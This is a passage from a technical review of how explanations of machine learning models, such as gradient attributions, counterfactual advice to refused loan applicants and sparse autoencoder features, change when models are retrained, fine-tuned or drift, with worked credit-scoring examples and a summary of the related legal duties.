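SmoothGrad's stability also comes with a loss of detail. If the altered copies cover most of the range of the data, everyone will get nearly the same explanation. As an extreme case, Caraker and colleagues point out that a method that gives every attribute an equal score is perfectly stable but useless as an explanation. Meyer and colleagues measured how little explanations changed after retraining, not how well they described the network, so their results do not show that SmoothGrad is better overall.

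### Training choices and their costs

Meyer and colleagues also compared training choices on the WHO dataset, retraining from scratch with the same starting weights. They trained the softplus networks with a weight decay of 0.001.

| Training choice | Change in weights | Change in gradients | Leading attributes and signs match | Test accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 3.50 | 0.150 | 18% | 93.9%, 93.7% |
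| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.003 | 30% | 93.4%, 92.5% |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 2.60 | 0.102 | 29% | 92.9%, 93.2% |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 1.97 | 0.076 | 39% | 91.5%, 92.6% |

Both changes had the predicted effect, and test accuracy fell by about half a point to two and a half points. But the match between leading attributes remained poor. The stronger weight decay reduced the change in gradients by a factor of 50 but raised the match only from 18 to 30 per cent. Weight decay probably shrinks the gradients, so the differences between them shrink too, even if their order still changes. Softplus with β = 5 gave the best match, although it only halved the change in gradients.

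Other settings also affect stability. On HELOC, lower learning rates, larger batches and fewer passes through the data all kept gradients more similar between training runs. Heljakka and colleagues found that lower learning rates and larger batches also kept predictions more similar. Meyer and colleagues think these settings give two training runs less opportunity to diverge. Pushing the settings too far interferes with learning. In one case, a rapidly falling learning rate effectively stopped training after about 20 passes.

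They recommend using softplus with the lowest possible β and the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy, and fine-tuning instead of retraining from scratch where possible. Fine-tuning also needs less computation, but the new network keeps whatever was arbitrary in the old one and may keep its mistakes.

All these methods work by making the network change less. This helps when the change comes from randomness or a new sample, but it could delay a necessary correction after concept drift. Weight decay strong enough to push every weight close to zero would make the explanations very stable, but the model would have learned almost nothing.

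### Drift over many retrainings

A lender that updates its model every month needs to know whether small changes accumulate. Caraker and colleagues retrained a model 50 times on artificial data with correlations of 0.9 between attributes, adding 5 per cent noise each time. The correlation between the new and original rankings of attributes fell from 1 to 0.65 by round 10 and 0.18 by round 31, then rose to 0.42 by round 50.

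They attribute the recovery to the noise reaching saturation. This could explain why the decline stopped, but not why the correlation more than doubled. The rankings may have shifted by chance, since highly correlated attributes can easily swap places. Repeating the retrainings without added noise would show how much of the drop came from the changing data.

Results can be much steadier on real data. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) studied card transactions in which the inputs shifted over time but their relation to fraud apparently did not. Between 54 and 70 per cent of the 376 attributes had changed significantly in each of four later periods.

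Two tests found no concept drift. A fraud classifier trained on the early period did not perform significantly worse on the later one. A second classifier, trained to tell early transactions from later ones, did no better when it also had the fraud labels. If the relation between the attributes and fraud had changed, the labels should have helped it tell the periods apart.

Ozechi explained an isolation forest, a model that flags a transaction as unusual if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the others. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five attributes it ranked highest with typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. Replacing the top five from the original model's explanations changed a retrained model's score 72 to 77 per cent as much as replacing the top five from the retrained model's own explanations, but still about 14 to 16 times as much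 as replacing five random attributes.

The ratio was 0.75 in the first period and 0.72 in the last, so the old explanations did not keep getting worse. Most of the loss may therefore come from switching to a different model rather than from accumulated drift. Retraining on the original data with a new seed would test this. The result may not extend to neural networks. The model was an isolation forest, which never uses fraud labels, so it could not have learned a new relation between the attributes and fraud.

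Explanations of credit models have also been stable across years. In *CredWise* (2026), SHAP rankings for 2017 and 2018 had a correlation of 0.996 and the same top five attributes, although borrowers' use of their available credit had shifted considerably. This comparison is between two evaluation periods, so it is stronger evidence that explanations stay stable when applicants change than when a model is retrained.

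The choice of background data can increase or reduce the apparent drift. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) compares three ways of adapting SHAP as borrowers change. Updating the background examples to match the current period gave the most consistent explanations from year to year. Recalibrating a simple linear stand-in for the model was about as stable but needed more computation. Such adjustments can keep outdated background examples from distorting explanations, but if the relations between inputs and outcomes have changed, the most stable explanation is not necessarily the most accurate.

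*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes a stability score based on the average change in attributions from each version to the next. A lender using it could miss gradual drift. If debt's share of the total attribution falls by one percentage point in each of 20 updates, each change looks negligible, but the share could fall from 40 to 20 per cent overall. Also comparing each version with the first would reveal the drift.

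### Fine-tuning language models

Researchers usually update language models by fine-tuning them, so they can track attributions during training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) fine-tuned two small language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five passes through the data (epochs). After each epoch, Dhayalkar ranked the words in the same 500 examples by attribution and compared the ranking with the previous one. The rankings changed most at the start and then settled, while accuracy improved only slightly.

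Dhayalkar also reports that attributions stabilized at epoch 3 in every run, but this follows largely from how stabilization is defined. The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average drift over that epoch and the next is no higher than the run's median. Five epochs give four drift values, one for each epoch from the second to the fifth. If drift falls steadily, the median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4. This is also the two-epoch average starting at epoch 3, so the stabilization point is epoch 3 for any model.

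A second experiment shows that attributions can be stable even when a network relies on a shortcut. Dhayalkar gave 80 per cent of the training examples an artificial marker that revealed the correct label. The marker's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3, while accuracy on normal examples remained high. For DistilBERT on a sentiment task, the best accuracy was 89.9 per cent with the markers and 91.2 per cent without them. Checking only for stable attributions or good accuracy might not have revealed the reliance on the marker.

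Attributions can also change because a model is improving. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) follows Olmo-3-7B-Think, a language model with seven billion weights, through several stages of training. The study starts with cases where an early version failed to follow an instruction, such as avoiding commas, and measures how much each part of the prompt favoured the wrong next token over the right one.

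Attributions changed most early in supervised fine-tuning, when the model learned from example answers, and less during later reinforcement learning. The model's preference for the wrong tokens weakened as training continued, so much of the change in attributions accompanied corrections. But the choice of cases probably exaggerates the improvement. The early version had failed on all of them, so a later version could look better even if it made just as many mistakes elsewhere.

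How much attributions vary between fine-tuned models probably depends on how far the weights move. When Caraker and colleagues randomly altered DistilBERT's trained weights, 88 per cent of word pairs had unstable rankings, compared with 14.5 per cent between models fine-tuned with different seeds. They fine-tuned for only one pass through 2,000 examples, so longer training might give a figure between the two. Altering the weights by a different amount would also change the 88 per cent figure.

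Other researchers study the difference between two versions of a model directly. *Delta-Audit* (2025) measures how a model's reliance on its inputs shifts after an update and relates that shift to changes in its behaviour. Ciaperoni and colleagues think comparing separate explanations of each version is a natural start but does not show why the behaviour changed. They want evidence that a suspected cause is specific to the update and that altering it changes the behaviour as predicted. They argue that regulators increasingly require this kind of documentation after a substantial modification, for instance under the EU AI Act.

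### Whether it is still the same model

Organizations usually treat a retrained network as a new version of the old one. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, asks what justifies calling a retrained system updated instead of replaced. Glukhov considers three possible grounds: the system's behaviour, its internal structure and the process that produced it.

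No finite number of tests can show that two networks agree on every input, though tests can show that they differ. Comparing their internal structure cannot settle whether they are the same either, because different weights can compute the same function. A shared training process helps only if someone has defined which differences between training runs are acceptable. Glukhov concludes that identity is a convention, and that anyone who compares models across retraining should state which one they use. This matters in practice because Annex VIII of the EU AI Act requires the identification and traceability of AI systems.

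The argument about structure is weaker for identifiable networks, because Glukhov accepts conventions such as a fixed order and scale for the hidden units. Retraining is a more serious problem because it changes the function itself, which no convention for writing the weights can undo.

The HELOC networks show how much the choice of standard matters when deciding whether retraining has updated a model or replaced it. Before and after retraining, they had about the same test accuracy, and SmoothGrad gave the same five leading attributes and signs for 90 per cent of cases, so by either standard the lender has updated its model. Plain gradients gave a different list for 99 per cent of cases, which would mean that the lender has replaced it. A lender that only needs reliable predictions of default can judge by accuracy, but one that has told applicants which attributes counted against them needs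 a stricter standard.

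## Reasons and advice given to people before a model is updated

When a retrained model relies on different attributes, the people it hurts most may be those who have already acted on an explanation of the old one. Suppose a lender uses the formula

score = income + 2 × history

where income is in thousands of dollars and history is the number of full years in the applicant's credit record. The lender approves scores of 50 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and two years of history scores 44, so the lender refuses her and tells her that an income of 46 would have been enough. She changes jobs, earns 46 and applies again before her third year of history is complete. By then the lender has retrained its model:

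score = 0.5 × income + 6 × history

The threshold is still 50, but she now scores 35. With two years of history, she would need an income of 76 to reach the threshold. The advice was correct for the model used when she was refused, but her second application was scored with a different model.

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a person's attributes that would reverse a model's decision. In symbols, it is the x′ that minimizes

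d(x, x′), subject to M(x′) = 1

where x is the person's current attributes, d measures the size of the change, and M(x′) = 1 means that model M approves. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, trace this definition to Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, and note that it is the usual basis for recourse, or advice on what a person could change to get a different decision. Advice is valid under a model if the model approves someone who has followed it exactly. An income of 46 was valid advice under the lender's first model and invalid under its second.

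Advice that recommends the smallest change sufficient to alter a model's decision leaves a person only just past the decision boundary. If retraining moves the boundary slightly the wrong way, the advice no longer works.

### How often advice fails

In an early test, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020, *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*) trained a model, generated advice for everyone who received an unfavourable decision, trained a second model with the same settings on different data, and counted how much of the advice became invalid. For bail decisions, the two datasets came from 1978 and 1980. With nearest-change advice, 91 per cent became invalid for a small neural network and 0.1 per cent for a larger one, although both networks were about 99 per cent accurate in both years. For logistic regression, 98 per cent became invalid.

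On German Credit, the second dataset was a corrected version of the first. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier, the failure rate was 0 per cent for nearest-change advice and 100 per cent for advice from a method that suggested only values found in the data. The results were probably this extreme because a linear model has a single flat boundary. If all the advice takes people just past it, one shift can invalidate all of the advice or none of it. Rawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the change in data, but for the neural networks, new random seeds may also have contributed.

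Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, separated these causes. They trained five networks on each of four datasets, generated advice from each network, and tested it on 1,000 changed networks per dataset. The eight kinds of change included new starting weights, resampled training data, a different layout and small random changes to the weights. On average, nearest-change advice stayed valid in 52 per cent of tests on the HELOC credit data and 68 per cent on the breast tumour data.

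On the tumour data, only 50 per cent of nearest-change advice still worked after retraining from new starting weights, compared with 96 per cent after small random changes to the existing weights. Yet across the four datasets, networks with new starting weights disagreed with the originals on only 4.6 per cent of test cases. Advice can fail much more often than this because it puts people near the boundary, where equally accurate networks are most likely to disagree. A lender that checked only how many decisions had changed after retraining could easily miss that much of its earlier advice no longer worked.

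Only one of the eight changes, randomly flipping up to 10 per cent of the training labels, altered how the attributes relate to the outcome. The survival rates therefore provide little evidence about concept drift.

### Asking for a larger change

Robust recourse adds a safety margin. Instead of requiring approval from the current model alone, it looks for the x′ that minimizes

d(x, x′), subject to Prob[M′(x′) = 1] ≥ p

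where M′ is a model drawn at random from a set of possible later models, and p is the required probability of success. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) estimates this probability by retraining the model several times, with different data samples, seeds or settings, and averaging the predictions.

Suppose the lender considers five later models equally likely. Given the applicant's credit history, they require incomes of 44, 46, 47, 50 and 58 thousand dollars. An income of 46 is enough under two of the five, so p is 0.4. She must earn 50 to reach 0.8, and 58 to be approved under all five. These three incomes would require raises of 6, 10 and 18 thousand dollars.

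Rawal and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that advice is more likely to fail if it requires smaller changes. For linear models whose boundary moves a distance δ against the applicants, they derive a failure rate of 1 − e^(−ρδ), where 1/ρ is the average distance the advice takes people past the old boundary. If both distances are 1, 63 per cent of the advice fails. If δ is still 1 but the average distance past the old boundary is 3, 28 per cent fails.

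One of the first methods for robust recourse was ROAR, from *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021). It searches for advice that works even under the least favourable model within a fixed distance of the current one, but it does not always find the best such advice. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari, 2025) compared ROAR with an exact method for logistic regression. It used a score, where lower is better, that combines the effort asked of a person with a penalty for falling short of approval. On loans to small businesses in California, with the total change in the weights limited to 0.5, ROAR's average score was 1.25 and the exact method's was 0.32. Some of the apparent disadvantage of robust advice therefore came from ROAR's search. The score also depends on which changes to the model are allowed. When every weight could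 change by 0.5 at once, the exact method's score rose to 0.53.

Kostrzewa and Zięba's results on HELOC show how much effort different methods require, measured as the average size of a change across all attributes, in units of each attribute's typical spread.

| How the method chooses advice | Advice still valid after a model change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest change, by gradient search | 52% | 0.44 |
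| Nearest suitable training example | 83% | 0.86 |
| Must survive small random changes to the weights (APΔS) | 95% | 0.36 |
| Must work for most networks retrained on resampled data (BetaRCE) | 98% | 0.92 |
| Must be in a stable region (RobX, moderate setting) | 100% | 0.96 |
| Must be in a very stable region (RobX, strict setting) | 100% | 1.37 |

The strict version of RobX requires people to change about three times as much as nearest-change advice does. The moderate version also reached 100 per cent, so the extra effort brought no measurable benefit in this test. A larger change does not guarantee robustness. Copying the nearest suitable training example takes almost as much effort as following BetaRCE's advice, but fails far more often.

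APΔS appears to avoid the trade-off, since its advice was both easier to follow and more robust than the nearest-change advice. This is possible because the gradient search for the nearest change does not always find the smallest one. But on the tumour data, only 11 per cent of APΔS's advice remained valid when the model was retrained from new starting weights, compared with 94 per cent after small changes to the existing weights.

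Kostrzewa and Zięba set the range of weight changes for APΔS by briefly fine-tuning each network. On the tumour data, no weight moved by more than 0.008. When they instead set the range from networks with different starting weights, it was at least 80 times as wide, and APΔS found no advice for any case they tried. Because of symmetries such as reordering hidden units, a limit on weight changes wide enough to cover retraining also covers many models that no lender would use.

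### Advice that holds across near-equal models

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, define the possible later models by their accuracy. Their method looks for the nearest change that would work under every model in the Rashomon set, the models that fit the data about equally well. Since the full set is too large to compute, they approximate it with an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ̂:

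½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) ≤ ε

Here ε is the extra error allowed, and H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the training error rises as the weights move in each direction. The ellipsoid is longest in the directions where the error rises least. If the score is θᵀx, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a person with attributes x is

θ̂ᵀx − √(2ε xᵀH⁻¹x)

ElliCE accepts advice only if this worst-case score reaches the threshold. The square root is therefore a safety margin whose size depends on the person's attributes.

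Suppose the lender's two records of income now have a correlation of 0.99. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, the lender fits a linear model by squared error, and ε is 0.01. Someone one standard deviation above average on both records needs a margin of 0.10. Someone one standard deviation above average on stated income but average on the other record needs 0.71, because few past applicants had such a mismatch and models with nearly equal error give different predictions for them. The method therefore favours combinations of attributes that are common in the data.

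For a neural network, Turbal and colleagues apply the formula only to the last layer of weights and keep the earlier layers fixed, so the guarantee does not cover retraining from scratch, which replaces the hidden units. ElliCE still did well in tests with networks retrained from different seeds. On the HELOC data, all its advice worked under every retrained network, compared with 83 per cent for the competing method T:Rex. ElliCE's advice required somewhat larger changes, with an average distance of 3.53 against 3.12. The test varied only the seeds, so it doesn't show whether the advice would still work after retraining on new data.

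### Sharing the burden with the lender

Robust advice can also be harder on some groups than others. Ganesh and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently flexible models, a person's chance of approval across the Rashomon set rises with the share of similar past cases that had favourable outcomes. Refusing people in a region where almost everyone repaid would add a lot of error, so few models in the set refuse them. Setting p high therefore steers people towards such regions, which usually reflect the majority's behaviour. In hiring, for example, robust advice may favour getting a formal degree over teaching oneself.

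Across 36 public datasets, Ganesh and colleagues found that when advice had a higher survival rate, the gap between groups in "social burden" was generally larger. A group's social burden is its refusal rate multiplied by the average effort its members need to make.

They propose that the developer should do some of the work. When updating the model, the lender would train k models of similar accuracy and deploy the one that honours the most past advice. If each model independently has a probability p of approving a particular applicant, the chance that at least one does is

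1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 0.5 and three models, this is 87.5 per cent, and the applicant has to do nothing extra.

As the number of models grows, the greatest benefit goes to people with lower values of p. The gain is largest at p = 0.5 with two models, at about 0.23 with ten, and at about 0.05 with 100, where the chance of approval rises from 5 to 99 per cent. Ganesh and colleagues expect people with middling values of p to benefit most, because they are likely to be near the decision boundary, but this holds with two models and not with ten or 100. A long enough search could therefore get an applicant approved even if nearly all equally good models would reject them. Ganesh and colleagues warn that lending to someone who is very unlikely to repay can be predatory.

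In practice, the lender must use one model for everyone, which limits both the benefit and this risk. If one applicant would be approved only by model A and another only by model B, the lender cannot honour both pieces of advice. In the experiments, choosing among ten models helped most when a moderate share of the advice was already valid, but even 100 models made little difference when almost none was valid. The lender's choice gives applicants no protection if they apply elsewhere.

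### When many people follow the advice

Advice can also change the data the lender later uses for retraining. Suppose the lender approves groups in which at least 80 per cent of people repay. Of 100 past applicants with only one credit card, 90 repaid. The lender therefore advises 100 refused applicants, of whom 50 would repay, to close their extra cards. They do, but this does not make them more likely to repay. The one-card group now has 200 people, and 140 of them, or 70 per cent, repay. After retraining, the lender refuses the whole group, including people who had only one card to begin with.

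*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls advice performatively valid if it still works after the decision-maker refits the best possible model to data that include people who followed it, whatever their share of the data. In the paper's main example, a company screens applicants for programming jobs. A master's degree teaches useful skills, so it should remain a sign of a good applicant even if many applicants get one. Activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is easy to fake with automated tools, and if enough people fake it, it will no longer improve an applicant's chances under the retrained model.

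A degree causes programming skill, which in turn causes GitHub activity. König and colleagues prove that advice can become invalid when it targets effects of the outcome, or when those effects influence which advice a person gets. They recommend advising people to change only causes. In their experiments, advice designed to improve people's actual qualifications remained valid in a wide range of settings, while standard counterfactual explanations often did not. To follow this recommendation, a lender needs to know which attributes are causes, and a model's weights or attributions do not show this.

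Advice can fail even without retraining when the number of places is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulated applicants who competed in repeated rounds. If everyone who was refused aims for the last round's lowest successful score and they reapply together, they raise the score needed to succeed. Only about 40 per cent of those who completed standard advice and reapplied succeeded. Setting a higher target raised the success rate, but fewer people could complete the advice. The problem was worse when the advice had to remain valid for five rounds instead of one.

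### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B requires a creditor that refuses an applicant to give the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying she didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, so the duty applies to the model that made the decision.

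Regulation B's sample form lists both insufficient income and limited credit experience as reasons for refusing credit. The lender could give the applicant in the example insufficient income as the reason for her first refusal and limited credit experience as the reason for her next, and both notices could be accurate. The regulation does not require the lender to tell her what income would have been enough.

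In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar duty in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that EU data protection law entitles the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing only a complex formula does not satisfy this duty. The Court indicated that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it too concerns the decision already made.

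Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain significant decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The organization using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of "the decision taken". This wording refers to the original decision, not to what a later model would decide.

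Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. It is unclear whether the postponement covers Article 86, because the main duties for such systems are in a different chapter of the Act.

None of these three provisions requires a lender to honour its earlier advice after retraining its model. But if an applicant asks about a refusal after the update, the explanation must describe the version the lender used to refuse her, so the lender needs to keep that version.

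## Whether learned features are steadier than weights

A lender that keeps its old model can still explain old decisions, but it cannot tell from that model alone whether the retrained network works the same way. Comparing the weights helps little, because they can change without changing the function the network computes. Many researchers therefore study learned features instead. If the same features reappeared after retraining, a description of the network based on those features could stay correct even if every weight had changed.

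Researchers usually find features with a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, which has its own random seed. Two autoencoders trained on the same network may therefore produce different lists of features. Researchers need to know how large this difference is before they compare the features of separately trained networks, or of one network before and after fine-tuning.

### Three features in two dimensions

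A hidden unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In a language model, these might be legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Under the leading hypothesis, superposition, a network has more features than hidden units, so the features overlap and are difficult to separate (summarized in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, 2026). Some researchers argue instead that seemingly unrelated triggers can develop from one chain of related patterns.

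Suppose a lender's network has to record three rare facts about an applicant, but one of its layers passes on only two values, which can be positive or negative. The network can give each fact its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

- past bankruptcy: (1, 0)
- foreign address: (−0.5, 0.87)
- joint application: (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds up the directions of the facts that apply. To check for a fact, a later layer multiplies each of the two values by the matching entry of that fact's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. For an applicant with only a past bankruptcy, the values are (1, 0). The three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct because only the bankruptcy applies.

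If the applicant also has a foreign address, the values are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. These readings identify the right facts, but at half strength. If all three facts apply, the directions cancel and the values are the same as for an applicant to whom none applies. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are active at once.

In this network, the first value rises with a bankruptcy and falls with either of the other facts, so a weight that multiplies it acts on all three. Each fact still has its own direction. If retraining turned all three directions by the same angle, the weights used to measure the facts would change, but the measurements could stay exactly the same. A researcher who knew the directions could describe the network the same way before and after retraining.

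### Training a sparse autoencoder

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. To look for them, researchers run many inputs through the network, record the values h in one layer, and train the autoencoder to reproduce those values from a small number of features. The original network does not change. The basic form is

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Here z has one entry for each feature, and usually many more entries than h. The encoder weights W₁ determine which inputs activate a feature and how strongly. Each column of the decoder weights W₂ is the direction that a feature adds to the reconstruction ĥ. As *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out, training minimizes

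‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1, because the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the entries of z smaller.

For the applicant with only a past bankruptcy, the direction (1, 0) reproduces the values exactly with a coefficient of 1. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1. Two other directions, one 30 degrees to each side, could together reproduce the values exactly, but each would need a coefficient of 0.58, for a total penalty of 0.115, so the penalty slightly favours the bankruptcy direction.

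A common variant called TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each input and sets the others to zero, instead of using such a penalty.

In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported using this general approach to split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. But an autoencoder is itself a neural network that starts from random weights, and its training can produce many different solutions.

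### One network, two autoencoders

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random seed. An autoencoder's features come in an arbitrary order, so they matched each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other to maximize the average similarity of the pairs. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. They matched features by encoder weights and again by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case.

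Autoencoders with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with a quarter as many features for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up a network's hidden-unit values but does not give a complete list of the features the network uses.

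The size of the autoencoder makes a large difference to how many features match between runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a very small autoencoder, with 15 features, five times. On average, 93 per cent of the features, or 14 of the 15, matched between runs. This test used a looser matching rule, based on a single cosine, but Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller autoencoders. Overlap also rose with longer training.

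Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) offer a more optimistic explanation in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a network builds its hidden-unit values from a fixed list of M features, using at most K of them for any input. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, no other list can reproduce all the values exactly with fewer than K features per input, and any list of fewer than M features needs at least 2K of them for some inputs.

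Their intuition is that someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the single word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree alone, this person would need a second word to remove the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient once each appears alone.

Peng and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, an autoencoder too small for the full list should recover the most common features first, and larger autoencoders should keep those and add rarer ones. The researchers tested this on two language models that turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, which went up to 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their features, depending on the pair of collections. For principal component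 analysis, a standard method that does not look for sparse features, the figure was at most 15 per cent and mostly zero.

These results are compatible with the low overlap on Llama. Seventy per cent of 4,000 features is about 2,800, or 2 per cent of the features in an autoencoder with 131,000. A small core of common features could persist while most of the rest depended on the seed. As Peng and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not show that real networks have a fixed list of features, but the persistence of features across sizes is evidence that they do.

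Matching directions may not be enough, because two features can point the same way but respond to different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) compared what matched features do in two image networks. For each pair, Li removed one feature's contribution from the network and measured how the output changed, then did the same with its partner. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

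Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. None passed when Li shuffled the partners. Similar results at the layer itself usually predicted a pass at the output. The squared difference between two features' contributions there, relative to the first feature's, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the features' activations agree across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If r is 1 and both c and ρ are 0.95, the difference is 0.195, below Li's limit of 0.25. If ρ falls to 0.7, the difference is 0.67, although the directions are as similar as before. A lender that compared only directions could therefore overestimate how many features had survived.

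### Unstable features in stable subspaces

An autoencoder may fail to find the same feature twice because the feature is noise, or because several descriptions of the same part of the network are equally good. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model. They counted a feature as stable if similar directions appeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and as unstable if they appeared in at most 5 per cent. Fifty-two per cent of features were stable and 10 per cent were unstable.

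Stable features also mattered more to the network. Removing them damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features often responded to punctuation or fragments of words, and were active less than half as often as the stable ones.

But the unstable features lay mostly in a subspace, meaning the set of all combinations of some directions, that was similar from one seed to the next. For example, if several features lie in one plane, two autoencoders may describe that same plane with different directions, one with directions at 0, 50 and 100 degrees and the other with directions at 25, 75 and 125 degrees.

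Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen. They created artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of those features in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 features almost every time, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the subspace was much less specific than a plane, with an effective size of 59 to 65 per cent of the layer's dimensions. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 per cent of a direction's squared length on average, so some overlap between seeds was inevitable. The artificial example is stronger evidence that the mechanism is possible than that it explains every unstable feature, which Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown. A shared subspace also gives a coarser explanation, like the total importance of a group of correlated attributes.

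### More consistent autoencoders

The type of autoencoder affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, with similar numbers of active features per word. HierarchicalTopK trains one autoencoder for several values of k at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
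|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the types that reproduced the hidden-unit values more accurately had fewer stable features. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent of the TopK features were still unstable after training on ten billion words and word pieces.

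One way to avoid the trade-off is to train several autoencoders, collect their features and initialize a new autoencoder with the ones that reappear most often. After brief further training, such autoencoders explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. This method requires several training runs instead of one.

A penalty on the autoencoder's weights can also make its features more consistent across seeds. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK autoencoders for the language model Pythia-70M. Among the features still in use after training, the share that recurred across seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

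However, the penalty also eliminated most features. In one comparison, it reduced the autoencoder's usable features from 16,384 to 1,699. If the percentages apply to these counts, the number of shared features rose from at most 330 to about 600, a much smaller relative increase than the rise in the percentages. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features would learn similar ones, but they did not test this.

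They also tested whether adding a feature's direction while the model wrote text moved the text towards the feature's label. The success rate rose from 6.3 per cent without the penalty to 13.0 per cent with it. But they excluded features without a valid label, which removed none of the 300 sampled without the penalty and 115 of the 300 sampled with it. Counting those 115 as failures would lower the second rate to 8.0 per cent.

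*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) presents ConSDL, which changes how active features are chosen. An ordinary autoencoder's encoder chooses them in one step. Its values can be inaccurate, and training then adjusts the decoder to fit them. ConSDL has no encoder. For each input, it runs a separate optimization to find the best sparse combination of features, and only then updates the features' directions. It also discourages features that are active together from becoming nearly identical.

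With ConSDL, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84 across two image networks and two small language models, and the features' activations had an average correlation of 0.78. The cosine was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six other methods, but only 1.9 per cent higher than the best competing figure. The correlation was 35.9 per cent higher than the average, but only 13.3 per cent higher than the best competing figure. ConSDL therefore improved agreement about when features are active much more than agreement about their directions. It requires more computation, and Choi and colleagues did not test it on models with billions of weights.

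On artificial data with known features, methods that agreed more between seeds also recovered the true features better, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations. This supports using consistency between seeds as a check on real networks, where nobody knows the true features. But results can also agree for reasons unrelated to the true features, for example because every run started from the same arbitrary weights.

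### Networks trained separately

Even a perfectly consistent autoencoder would show only that one network has stable features. A lender that retrains its network from scratch needs to know whether the new network has the same features.

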